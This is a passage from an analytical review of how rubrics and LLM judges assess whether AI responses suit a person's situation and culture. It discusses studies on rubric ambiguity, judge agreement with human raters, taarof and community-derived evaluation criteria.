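A developer could find the missing priorities by asking people to choose between responses that are each better on a different criterion. Pan and colleagues tried this with data from 80 raters, using at most four such choices from each to narrow down that rater's weights. The narrower weights picked a response in 110 more of the 4,847 comparisons held back for testing. The rater had preferred one response in 106 of those 110, and the weights picked the wrong one in 16 of the 106, or 15 percent. When one response was at least as good on every criterion, the error rate was only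 0.7 percent. A few choices evidently give some information about a person's priorities, but they are an unreliable guide to hard cases.

Clear priorities also leave open whose assessment of each criterion to use. Two people could agree that kindness matters most to the daughter and still disagree about which answer is kinder. In one set of 2,707 comparisons, a rule applied to a rater's own scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness contradicted that rater's overall choice 0.6 percent of the time. When the rule used the average scores of three other raters instead, it contradicted that choice 28.8 percent of the time.

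### What a criterion's wording decides

An evaluator might use one broad criterion, such as "responds sensitively", to assess whether a response suits its context. The judge then has to decide what sensitivity means. It could mean using a warm tone, withholding the figures or being candid about the outlook, and these interpretations can favour different answers.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a language model can settle on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion or argument people would often have about it. One of the paper's examples is a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric uses phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", whose meanings vary between political traditions.

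Defining a rubric's terms helps, but their boundaries may still be unclear. For example, a rubric may require an answer to acknowledge hard news without specifying whether "This is a serious illness" counts. Even physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. When pairs of physicians judged the same replies for Hisada and colleagues, they agreed on 75.6 percent of the criteria, for a kappa of 0.51.

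Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement between judges could make the problem worse, since nobody would notice that the term had other readings. This is a good reason not to treat a high kappa as proof that a criterion is clear. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how often a judge's reading changes a verdict. They also accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful.

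They describe a possible check from content moderation, in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who write the policy. An evaluator could paraphrase "responds sensitively" as "uses a warm tone" and as "lets the person decide how much to hear". If the two paraphrases favoured different answers to the daughter, the rubric would need two criteria and a rule for weighing them.

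The wording of a criterion may also predict the verdict before the judge sees a response. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained classifiers on the text of HealthBench criteria, without the conversations or replies. The classifiers predicted better than chance whether an LLM judge would mark a criterion as met. They also did so on a benchmark of research questions.

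This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the replies, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. A classifier could learn that most replies recommend seeing a doctor while few ask about other medicines. Bagaria and colleagues therefore reversed the meaning of some replies and criteria, and found that the judge often kept its original verdict. But the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the reversed versions, so the result is weak evidence about current judges.

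The experiment does suggest checking how many responses pass each criterion. If nearly every response passes a criterion about tone, that criterion adds the same points to almost every score and does little to help identify the response that fits. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found that judges often marked broad criteria as met by both good and bad responses, which led to many ties.

### Criteria written for one case

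Defenders of rubrics can reply that criteria can take the context into account. Someone who knows that the daughter's father received his diagnosis yesterday can write "doesn't give survival figures unless she asks for them", and a judge that knows nothing about her could apply this correctly. The student would have a different rubric, so the same answer to the same message could receive a different score.

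Hisada and colleagues' study shows how large the effect can be. One HealthBench conversation, about acute chest pain, was originally in Brazilian Portuguese, and its criteria required Brazilian emergency numbers. The researchers first translated the conversation and criteria into Japanese without adapting them. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and scored 0.51. The same reply scored 0.84 under criteria adapted to Japan. None of the 54 replies from the 18 models met the translated criterion on emergency calls, but 48 met the adapted one.

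Such errors can be hard to see in a model's average score. Across the whole benchmark, adaptation raised the average by only 0.027 and left the ranking of models largely unchanged. But when the judge rescored the same replies to the same questions, 17.7 percent of its verdicts changed on criteria the researchers had modified, compared with 7.3 percent on criteria they hadn't.

Dhole and Agichtein's results also support using specific criteria. Judges from the Qwen family were better at choosing a physician's response over a bad one when they had criteria written for that question than when they had broader criteria or none. The comparison was fairly easy, though, because the bad responses came from a model following criteria for unrelated questions and were likely to miss many of the criteria written for the question being judged. Choosing between two good answers meant for different people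 would be a harder test.

The defence also assumes that whoever writes the criteria knows the situation. A physician who sees only "how long do people with stage 4 pancreatic cancer live?" has to guess who is asking, just as the assistant does. The physician could still reward an answer for offering a choice, but couldn't write separate rubrics for the student and the daughter.

Specific criteria are also expensive. Hisada and colleagues budgeted an hour of physicians' time, or about 11,000 yen, per conversation, even though GPT-5.5 had drafted the adaptations. At that rate, adapting all of HealthBench would take about 5,000 hours, and adding a second asker for each question would take more.

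The specialists rewrote only 4.4 percent of the criteria from scratch. Hisada and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 could handle local details such as drug names and phone numbers, but that physicians were needed to change weights and to remove or split criteria. Their evidence for the second claim is weaker because they had instructed the model not to make those changes.

Rubrics written by experts can also contain mistakes. Over a third of the problems that the researchers corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench. One criterion deducted 8 points for correct first-aid instructions. In another case, a reply could gain 7 points and lose 10 for the same advice to stop a medicine, apparently because several physicians had contributed criteria without reconciling them.

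Having a model write the criteria would be cheaper. When Dhole and Agichtein asked Qwen3-14B to do so without examples, its criteria matched physicians' poorly, but they improved when the model received rubrics for similar questions. This method could fail for the daughter. The student's question has exactly the same words as hers, so a system that searched by wording could retrieve a rubric that rewards survival figures.

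### Testing and repairing reusable rubrics

Writing one rubric for many prompts takes less work than writing one for each. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these shared rubrics work and repairs some of their faults.

Three LLM judges first check that each criterion covers a single behaviour, is consistent, is concrete enough to apply, makes clear when it applies, and can be assessed from the information available. The last check could reveal that the record leaves out part of the situation. For example, "suits a relative of the patient" should fail if the record doesn't say who is asking. But the judges check one criterion at a time, so a rubric could pass every check and still have no criterion for whether the response fits the situation, or no way to resolve a conflict between criteria.

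Another test measures applicability, the share of a rubric's criteria that are relevant to a typical prompt. On one dataset, it ranged from 3 percent for a rubric from the Auto-Rubric method to 82 percent for one from AgentEval. *PReMISE*'s 20 criteria averaged 58 percent. High applicability isn't always a good sign. AgentEval's criteria applied more often to prompts from other datasets than to those they were written for, which suggests that they were very general. A criterion such as "is clear" applies to both the student and the daughter but does little to show what either needs.

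The other tests measure how consistently judges apply the rubric, how well it predicts people's preferences and how easily a response can exploit it. None of the six methods that Roy and colleagues compared did best on all of these.

One solution is to remove criteria that distinguish responses without showing which is better. For instance, many pairs of responses differ in length, but people may prefer the longer one only half the time. Choosing criteria that favored the preferred response raised the judges' accuracy in predicting preferences from 65.0 to 68.6 percent, about the same as Auto-Rubric's 68.7 percent, but reduced applicability from 58 to 34 percent.

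The second repair targets responses that earn a high score while violating the purpose of a criterion. One model deliberately wrote such responses as attacks, and another checked whether they were exploits. The repair assistant could then add a condition for when the criterion applies, list things that earn no credit, or cap the score. The share of successful attacks fell from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, and agreement between judges barely changed (Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.53 to 0.52). In the cancer rubric, this kind of edit could deny credit for "I'm so sorry" when a list of unrequested figures follows it.

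The first repair could also make a rubric worse for the daughter. The data pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response but don't record the asker's situation. If most people who ask about cancer survival want figures, the rejected response would often score higher on a criterion for letting the asker choose, and the repair might remove that criterion. An evaluator could avoid this by collecting preferences separately for students and relatives, then specifying whom each criterion applies to.

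### Can a rubric include implicit norms?

People follow implicit norms without having an agreed wording for them. To include such norms in a rubric, *PReMISE* derives criteria from people's choices, so nobody has to state the norms first. A model compares the preferred and rejected responses in 1,000 pairs and proposes criteria that might explain the difference. On one dataset, it made 3,151 proposals, which the method merged and filtered down to 20.

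The resulting rubrics capture only part of what people care about. Random guessing would predict about half of people's choices, so predicting 68.6 percent is a modest success. Some of that success comes from the judge's own knowledge. With Qwen3-32B, a smaller judge, the repaired rubric did worse than no rubric.

Examples may convey some of what criteria miss. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest giving a judge past cases and their verdicts as legal-style precedents, then asking which one a new case most resembles. For the cancer question, one precedent could be the student who received the dense answer, and another the daughter who received the brief one. The suggestion is speculative, and the judge would still need enough information about the next person who asks the question to decide which precedent applies.

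## Do LLM judges notice misfit that people notice?

A judge may be given the facts about the daughter's father and a criterion for acknowledging hard news, and still pass a reply that most relatives would find cold. To show that a judge misses what people notice, a study has to give both the same response, background and criterion, and find that they still disagree. Most studies leave out at least one of these, so what looks like a lack of skill may be the result of missing information or a vague criterion.

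Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, come closest to this design, although they studied responses from people. They collected 343 transcripts of research interviews from 14 projects and wanted a model to rate the interviewees' responses. To test whether a model could do this, they had three experienced people rate each of 100 excerpts on eight measures, such as whether a response answers the interviewer's question and whether it shows why an experience matters to the speaker. Both the people and the models worked from the excerpt, the one before it and a short description of the project.

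GPT-5.4's ratings had an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74 with the median human rating, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's had 0.68. People's ratings had an average alpha of 0.70 with one another. Comparison with a median favors the models, so these figures don't show that GPT-5.4 rates better than people do, but they are evidence against the idea that LLM judges generally miss misfit that people notice. GPT-5.4's highest alpha, 0.87, was for whether a reply showed personal significance, which interviewees often leave implicit.

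The researchers also examined the five largest disagreements on each measure, 40 cases in total. In ten, the interviewee had given a short confirmation, such as "mm-hmm" or "No. Not really", and the model rated it lower than people did on most measures. In 19, the interviewee had used language from a particular community without explaining it, as when Marines mentioned "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war). This second group may reveal a weakness, but only if such language is less common in the other excerpts. If half of them contain it, chance alone would produce about 20 such cases.

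The low marks for short replies are more worrying for anyone judging assistants, because a short reply is sometimes best. If the daughter writes that she doesn't want the figures after all, "That's fine, we can leave them" may suit her better than a paragraph.

Agreement also depended on how the prompt worded the criterion. GPT-5.4's alpha for judging whether a reply answered the question was 0.76 with the original wording, but fell to 0.66 with one rewording and 0.54 with another. A researcher who had tried only the last wording might have concluded that the model was poor at recognising relevance.

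### Taking people literally

An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse on a task that required inferring what speakers meant. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models each read 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers and write one sentence per excerpt about what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 sentences, and three trained people each scored the same sample of 60.

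In one excerpt, the interviewer says, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", which a model interpreted as astonishment. People rated this interpretation 4.89 out of 5 on average. Claude gave it 2 for faithfulness because it introduced information "not explicitly stated". The interviewer never mentions being astonished, but "oh my god" is a common way of showing it.

Claude also made the opposite mistake. A speaker said, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker describes extensive experience as an educator. People gave this 2.22, while Claude gave it 5 and called it faithful. The shortened excerpt the researchers quote doesn't mention extensive experience, so a literal reader should have objected here too. Claude may have rewarded the sentence for being on the same topic.

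Han and colleagues conclude that people valued inferring what the speaker meant, while the judge, Claude, valued literal correspondence and correct form. The examples fit this, but the human raters' rubric rewarded implied meanings, while Claude applied a standard faithfulness criterion from Amazon's evaluation service, which concerned avoiding unsupported information. A person who applied that criterion strictly might also have marked "astonished" down. The researchers describe giving the full transcript to the human raters and to the models that wrote the sentences, but not to the judge.

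They also chose these excerpts because the scores differed so much, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur. Claude scored coherence separately, but gave full marks to 59 of the 60 sentences, so that score could hardly distinguish good interpretations from bad ones. A fairer test would give a current model the transcript and the human raters' rubric.

### Persona, tone and culture

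Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested judges on 3,486 yes-or-no questions about whether a response met a single criterion. They sorted the criteria into 13 types. The table shows three of these and the overall result:

| Percent correct | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role or persona | 71 | 82 | 72 | 78 |
| Style and tone | 79 | 87 | 79 | 79 |
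| Order of items | 80 | 95 | 61 | 89 |
| All criteria | 78 | 86 | 71 | 81 |

Persona criteria, which test whether a response keeps to its assigned role, were the hardest type for Qwen3 and gpt-oss. But three of the four judges did better on tone than they did overall, so the judges weren't generally bad at style. The hardest type for GPT-4o was the order of items, which has nothing to do with social sensitivity.

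The labels in this benchmark come mostly from other models. Four models judged every criterion, and the researchers dropped those on which all four agreed. The labels for the rest come from later agreement among the four models or between two stronger ones. If every model overlooked the same misfit, the test would omit the case or mislabel it. Such cases may be rare, since the four models' unanimous judgments were right 96.6 percent of the time on a set labelled by people. But that figure covers all kinds of criteria, and models could share more mistakes about persona than about word counts.

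People agreed with the final labels in 85 percent of the 160 cases they checked. If the labels for persona are about as accurate, some of the judges' apparent mistakes will be errors in the labels.

Some of the real mistakes come from asking a judge for too much at once. On a sample of the questions, GPT-4.1 was right 63 percent of the time when it judged a whole list of criteria without explanation, and 82 percent when it took one criterion at a time and gave its reasoning first. If a judge misses a lapse in tone, a developer could try the second method before concluding that the model can't recognise one.

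In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six LLM judges scored replies to 56 English requests about violence and similar harms. The judges disagreed most on whether a reply took account of cultural cues in the request, with an alpha of 0.03, compared with 0.90 on whether it refused. On the safety of advice and decisions in areas such as finance, where most verdicts were "safe", their alpha was −0.04 despite 74 percent raw agreement.

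The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether people would have agreed more. Many of the replies to the violent requests were refusals, and it is hard to say what would make a refusal to help plan an attack culturally sensitive. The researchers read some of the explanations by one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that it interpreted the criterion inconsistently, sometimes looking for any mention of a culture and sometimes for discrimination or stereotypes. A clearer criterion might remove much of this disagreement.

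The same reading showed that Gemini was better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out, a problem that a clearer criterion may not solve. Gemini rated one English response safe although it lacked warnings, but rated the Hindi translation unsafe because warnings were missing. Its instructions included a question about warnings in both cases.

This matters for fit because many misfits are omissions. The dense answer never acknowledges the daughter's father or asks what she wants to know, but every sentence in it is true and clear. A judge that mainly checks the sentences an answer contains could approve them all. The observation comes from a small sample of one older judge's work, so it doesn't show that newer judges miss omissions, but it is a reason to test them.

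### Missing information or missing skill?

The same model can look skilled on one set of remarks and poor on another. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* used GPT-5.6 Luna to sort remarks by Brown and Levinson's four politeness strategies. Some remarks came from Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a secret enemy among them. The rest came from Zhao and Hawkins's study and were replies to people who had just performed or presented something.

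| | Werewolf | Replies to performers |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks | 43 | 135 |
| Agreement with human labels | 91 percent | 70 percent |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.59 |

In the second set, the judge recognised all 31 direct remarks but only 1 of the 14 off-record hints. The researchers attribute the gap to the human labellers having more information than the judge, which was given only the words. For example, "It was interesting" could be mild praise, but the labellers read it as a hint because they could see that the speaker had privately given the performance zero out of three.

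This explanation is plausible for the off-record remarks, but those remarks account for only 13 of the judge's roughly 40 mistakes. If the judge had used the private ratings to get all 13 right, its accuracy would have risen to about 80 percent, still well below 91 percent. The Werewolf set was also easier, because it contained only remarks that two researchers had labelled identically. Running the judge again with the private ratings would show how much of the gap is due to their absence.

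It is also debatable whether the judge was wrong about the hints. The performer who hears "It was interesting" doesn't know the speaker's private opinion either, so the judge had much the same evidence as the listener about how the remark would come across. It needed the rating only to determine what the speaker intended. When an assistant replies to the daughter, how the reply comes across usually matters more than what the assistant intended, so a judge needs to know about her situation more than about the assistant's aims.

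A model can also recognise a tone without that tone affecting its decisions. In the Werewolf study, DeepSeek models played 30 games, and the researchers replayed each day with one player's remarks rewritten to be blunter or friendlier. In a check of such rewrites, two researchers both recognised the intended tone at least 92 percent of the time. But in the replays, the other players' trust in the speaker changed by almost exactly as much as it did without the rewrites.

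Ignoring manners is probably sensible in a game where a friendly player may be lying, but it would be a fault when evaluating whether a reply fits its context. A judge might correctly label a reply as blunt when asked about its tone, yet give the bluntness no weight in an overall score. Testing whether judges can classify politeness therefore doesn't show whether they take it into account when scoring.

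### Better critics than writers

One defense of LLM judges is that a model may judge answers well even if it doesn't write good ones. Sieker and Zarrieß tested this by giving models the same items in both roles. Some items were questions with a false assumption, such as how old the current king of France is. A writer should say that France has no king, and a judge should notice whether an answer said so. On one set of such questions, Mistral-7B rejected the false assumption in only 2 percent of its own answers, but as a judge it classified over 30 percent of answers correctly.

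Another task tested small choices of wording, such as "the sun" instead of "a sun". Qwen3-14B was 56 percentage points more accurate at judging these choices than at making them. Across the three tasks, many of the 14 models did better as judges.

Three details weaken this evidence for LLM judges. Mistral had three labels to choose from, so 30 percent is about what guessing would achieve. The judges of false assumptions were told the assumption in their prompt, while the writers had to spot it themselves. Two of the strongest models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also reversed the pattern on the wording task. They chose the right word every time but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges.

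GPT-4o's results suggest that a model may be a poor judge of answers to questions it gets wrong itself. When it misjudged an answer to a question with a false assumption, its own answer to that question had also failed at least 95 percent of the time on both sets. The two smaller models in that task showed no consistent link. If the pattern holds for tone, a model that tends to recite figures to worried relatives may also be a poor judge of replies that do so.

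None of these tasks concerns what suits a particular person. *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (Ki, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing everyday fit. In the study, 234 people whose first language was Spanish, German or Chinese learned eight pieces of recent English slang and used them in messages to an imaginary friend. One group had only a social media post containing the word. The others also had an AI-written definition, a simpler version of the post, an AI-written explanation or a dictionary page. Two native speakers then rated each message out of ten on several qualities, including whether the slang suited the context.

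Native speakers rated messages higher when the writers had the AI explanation than when they had no help. An LLM judge gave higher ratings than the native speakers did, but its average scores still distinguished the five groups.

Averages like these can come out well even if a judge misses many individual mistakes. For example, a judge could miss a misuse of "reheat nachos," which means to produce a lesser version of an earlier song or album. One learner used the phrase about a pizza that seemed to have been baked twice. The AI-written definition the learner saw gave only the literal meaning. Native speakers gave the message 1.5 out of 10 for fitting the context, and gave 10 to a message that applied the phrase to recent music and films. A judge that also took the phrase literally would find nothing wrong with the pizza message.

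The cause of the high ratings therefore matters. A judge that overrates every message by the same amount can still compare two assistants fairly, but if it overrates messages only when it can't interpret the slang, subtracting a fixed amount won't correct its ratings. Such a judge might still show which version of an assistant is better on average, but it would be a poor way to catch individual replies that would embarrass a user.

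### When the response is spoken

A spoken response can fail through its delivery even when the words are right. For *Evaluating the Expressive Appropriateness of Speech in Rich Contexts* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 18 native Mandarin speakers annotated 16 hours of audiobooks, scoring from 0 to 5 how well the delivery of each line suited the story. In the paper's example, one character's line could sound reproachful or even angry on its own, but the conversation around it calls for restrained amusement.

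The researchers then played lines to models along with up to 15 lines of text from the story. The table shows how well the scores of some of the models correlated with the human ratings:

| Lines of context | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-MM | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

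Some context helped most models, as expected, since the right delivery depends on the story. But most of them got worse again as the text grew longer. Wang and colleagues think the text drew the models' attention away from the voice.

Experiments with their own judge, built from Qwen2.5-Omni, support this. Training it to write out its reasoning before scoring, which added still more text, lowered its correlation from 0.61 to 0.40. Also adjusting it to give more weight to the audio brought the correlation back to 0.61. In the finished system, a separate text model reads the story and predicts how the line should sound, and the judge compares the recording with that prediction. This system reached a correlation of 0.72 with 15 lines of context.

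Much of the finished system's lead comes from ordinary training on human ratings. The untrained model had a correlation of 0.09, and training on the annotators' ratings raised it to 0.45 before the researchers added any of their special methods. The other models had no such training, so their scores may be low partly because they had no examples of how these annotators used the scale.

A long user profile and a long rubric might distract an LLM judge from the tone of a written reply, much as a judge of spoken replies can neglect the voice. An evaluator could test this by adding irrelevant background in stages and checking whether the judge's agreement with people falls.

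### Conventions that no criterion states

Raters often follow conventions that their instructions don't mention. A teacher who marks essays by people learning English may treat 3 out of 5 as normal for a learner. An LLM judge that has only the words "some errors in grammar" may notice the same errors but give the essay a 2, because it compares the essay with the work of fluent writers.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two decision models (Jev and Perplexity's Decider) on 5,003 judgments from benchmarks with human labels, including ratings of learners' essays, chatbot replies and whole conversations. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text. Seven of the nine sets of judgments mostly used ordered levels, such as 1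 to 5. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On six of the seven, every LLM judge gave lower scores on average than people did.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated rating conventions could produce these low scores. This is reasonable because the human raters had each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges read the researchers' versions of the criteria and saw no scored examples. The learners' essays show how large the effect might be. Luna matched the human label 14 percent of the time and Gemini 30 percent, while individual raters matched the rounded average of the other raters 51 percent of the time.

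In one of its settings, the Decider also matched the human label 51 percent of the time. A model can evidently score these essays about as well as a human rater, although the Decider may have learned in training how such raters use a scale. The LLM judges' results therefore don't show that scoring the essays requires noticing something only people can see.

On most of the other sets, the judges did no worse than people. For whole conversations, weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, averaged 0.35 between the judges and the human labels, compared with 0.29 between individual raters and the average of the others. Readers who saw only the first figure might blame the judges for disagreement that also exists among people.

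LLM judges may agree with one another for reasons other than a shared convention. When Jev was confidently wrong, the judges gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. They might all be stricter than people, or all be missing the same thing. Adding judges wouldn't reveal which, since the new ones would probably agree too. A panel can also mislead when its members disagree, as in ContextAdapt's national security scenarios, where two judges outvoted a third and no person checked who was right.

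An evaluator can first adjust each judge's scores by their average difference from the human scores. This removes differences in strictness, and a few scored examples in the judge's prompt might have the same effect. If the judge still ranks the replies differently from people, something other than strictness is causing the disagreement.

Asking raters to choose between two replies avoids the problem that some score more strictly than others. For the cancer question, the evaluator could make a second version of the brief answer without the apology and the offer to go through the figures. People and judges would both read that the user's father was diagnosed yesterday, then choose the reply that better acknowledges her situation and lets her decide how much to hear. If people reliably chose the version with the apology and offer and a judge didn't, neither a strict scale nor missing information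 could explain the difference.

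## Whose norms should an evaluation use, and how are they found?

An evaluator who asks people to choose between two replies also has to decide which people to ask. The daughter's brother, her father's nurse and a family in another country might each prefer a different way of talking about the father's illness. To find the relevant norms, an evaluator can consult written sources, ask members of a community to rate replies, or observe people using an assistant in their own lives.

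Written norms are public and easy to reuse, so ContextAdapt could score 12 models against professional codes. But they include only what somebody thought to write down, and people don't always follow them.

### Ritual politeness in Iran

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say "Be my guest this time." The passenger should insist on paying, because the offer is part of taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) collected 30 kinds of taarof from 15 academic and cultural references and built 450 role-play scenarios around them. Five native speakers reviewed the scenarios and the behaviour expected in each.

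About 70 percent of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. For example, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first. But if an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting, the chief executive should accept it, since refusing could seem disrespectful. A model that refused every offer would do badly on the scenarios where taarof is out of place.

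The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 in each group. The table shows how often people and models did what the written norm required:

| Percent meeting the written norm | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 82 | 91 |
| Heritage speakers | 60 | 87 |
| Non-Iranians | 42 | 82 |
| Five models, in English | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The human results are more lasting. Native speakers departed from the written norm in 18 percent of the scenarios that called for taarof. Gohari Sadr and colleagues treat the speakers' score as a ceiling for models, but some of these departures may be as normal as following the norm. Iranians presumably sometimes accept a coffee without first refusing it, and a model that never did would be more formal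 than they are.

General politeness was a poor substitute for knowing the norm. A politeness classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's responses as polite, but only 41.7 percent did what taarof, the Persian custom of ritual politeness, required. For example, warmly thanking a taxi driver who offers a free ride is polite, but taarof requires the passenger to insist on paying.

### Accepting a range of answers

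Ratings by members of a community can reveal unwritten norms. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, treat the right style for a reply as depending on the situation, the speakers' relationship and their culture. They worked with four professors who study culture and communication to choose six situations, such as accepting food or giving critical feedback, and eight relationships, such as husband and wife or boss and employee. OpenAI's o3 wrote a conversation for each of the 48 combinations, with five possible replies that make much the same point in different styles.

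In one conversation, a person who failed an exam is asked by a friend what changed afterwards. In the proud reply, the person boasts of a superior study routine and predicts success in every future exam. In the humble reply, the person treats the failure as a reminder to work harder. Three people from each of eight countries (the United States, India, China, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands, Mexico and Nigeria) picked the reply they found most appropriate.

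The benchmark accepts a range of replies for each country. For replies numbered from 1 to 5, the range is the average of the raters' choices plus or minus 0.674 standard deviations, which would cover the middle half of the choices if they were normally distributed.

A range is more realistic than a single right answer, but this one assumes that preferences cluster around the average. Suppose two raters choose reply 1 and the third chooses reply 5. The range runs from about 0.8 to 3.9, so after rounding the benchmark accepts replies 2, 3 and 4, which nobody chose, and rejects reply 5. Accepting any reply that a rater chose would avoid both problems, but one careless rater could then make a poor reply count as acceptable.

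Five models picked replies for each country. On average, 64 percent of their choices fell within the accepted range for both the United States and the Netherlands, compared with 52 percent for Japan and 49 percent for India. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 71 percent for the United States and 46 percent for both Japan and India. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models adapt best to Western norms.

They may be right, but the width of the ranges also affects the scores. In the researchers' example, a range from 1.25 to 2.67 accepts three of the five replies, so a model that guessed would be right 60 percent of the time. If the three American raters disagreed more than the three Indian raters, the American questions were easier.

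Three raters can't represent India, as the researchers acknowledge, and every conversation was in English. Still, the ratings suggest that a list of national customs would miss a lot. For instance, the Indian raters favoured more gratitude at work than within the family, where people may regard help as a duty.

### Generating norms for a situation

No developer can recruit raters for every situation that users bring to an assistant. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train one model to generate the norms that apply to a situation, and a second model uses them to write the response. In their example, someone asks for advice about sunscreen, and the norms lead the second model to also recommend clothing that suits local expectations.

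The researchers started with 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote scenarios in which someone follows a norm, breaks it or hasn't yet acted. The first model learned to state the norm in each case, which teaches it to distinguish what people do in a story from what their community approves of.

The table shows results on 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark that lists the relevant norms for each question. Coverage is the share of responses with at least one claim that matches a listed norm. Faithfulness is the share of a response's claims about norms that match a listed norm, averaged over responses. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, wrote all the responses, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged them.

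| Source of the norms | Coverage, percent | Faithfulness, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 52 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with three examples | 74 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 77 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84 | 49 |

Simply stating the norms produced most of the improvement. The special training added a few points, but that gain is doubtful. When two people checked responses to 50 of the questions, coverage was 73 percent with the trained model and 75 percent with the version that had only three examples. Claude Opus 5.5, without the special training, had the highest coverage.

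A response also earns coverage credit for mentioning a norm whether or not the user needs to hear it. A tourist might welcome advice on modest clothing, but a lifelong resident might find it patronising. With 610 norms for 124 places, each place has about five, which is too few to represent the differences within any of them.

An evaluator could still use such a model to write a first draft of the norms. For the cancer question, it might propose "Find out how much a relative wants to know before giving survival figures." Nurses and patients' relatives could correct the draft before a judge applied it, which would take them less time than rating hundreds of replies.

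### Culture in the test itself

Cultural assumptions can also affect tests that seem unrelated to culture. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls for "intentionally cultural evaluation", in which researchers examine the assumptions behind what they test, the circumstances in which they test it and how they score it.

Even the norms for writing an email vary by culture. Korean emails to a superior often begin with a remark about the season or the weather, which an evaluator using a rubric that rewards brevity could mark down as padding. Raters from different cultures also use scales differently. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. A reply that averages 4.5 in Chicago and 3.8 in Osaka may therefore be equally welcome in both cities.

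The circumstances of a test include its language. Korean speakers choose a level of formality in almost every sentence, and one user posted about feeling a little offended when ChatGPT suddenly spoke informally. The user had thought of it as an assistant and now supposed it was more of a friend. An English translation would probably hide the change in formality.

*Culture is Everywhere* is a position paper with no experiments, but the taarof study provides some evidence for its claim about language. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, GPT-4o's score on those calling for taarof rose by 33 points, and DeepSeek V3's rose from 37 to 69 percent. A team that tested only in English would have greatly underestimated what these models knew about taarof.

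Oh and colleagues want researchers to examine every choice in this way, which few teams have the resources to do, and they don't say which choices to examine first. It would take less work to change one circumstance at a time, such as the language, and look more closely at the ones that change the scores. Oh and colleagues also warn that an LLM judge has its own cultural frame. If one model supplies the norms, writes the reply and judges it, nothing in the process will correct a mistaken idea of what Koreans or Iranians expect.

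### Criteria from the community

Community members who rate replies may still be using somebody else's criteria. Leibo and colleagues compare raters who work for developers to juries, because the raters may be applying a company's instructions rather than their own preferences. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) propose that communities supply the criteria, or axes, themselves. Participants learn about the task, talk to the assistant, label what they notice in its responses and then meet to agree which qualities matter.

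In a pilot, 11 US students at MIT and 15 professionals from India tried a history assistant meant for high-school students. They weren't given a list of qualities to look for. The MIT students' labels for one short account of Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" to "racially biased". The MIT group ended up with six evaluation axes and the Indian group with 11. Both groups wanted empathy and a suitable level of difficulty. The MIT group also wanted the assistant to admit the limits of its knowledge, while the Indian group wanted it to challenge false premises and avoid telling students how to think.

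The discussions brought out distinctions that a rating would not. One participant said that a US student who asks about the first president should obviously hear about George Washington, but that an answer about the invention of printing should look beyond the West. The two groups also used "bias" differently, the Indian group mainly for religious and colonial bias and the MIT group for racial and cultural framing. Leibo and colleagues notice a similar problem in a study where many groups agreed that chatbots should put factuality first, though the groups would presumably have disagreed about which statements were facts.

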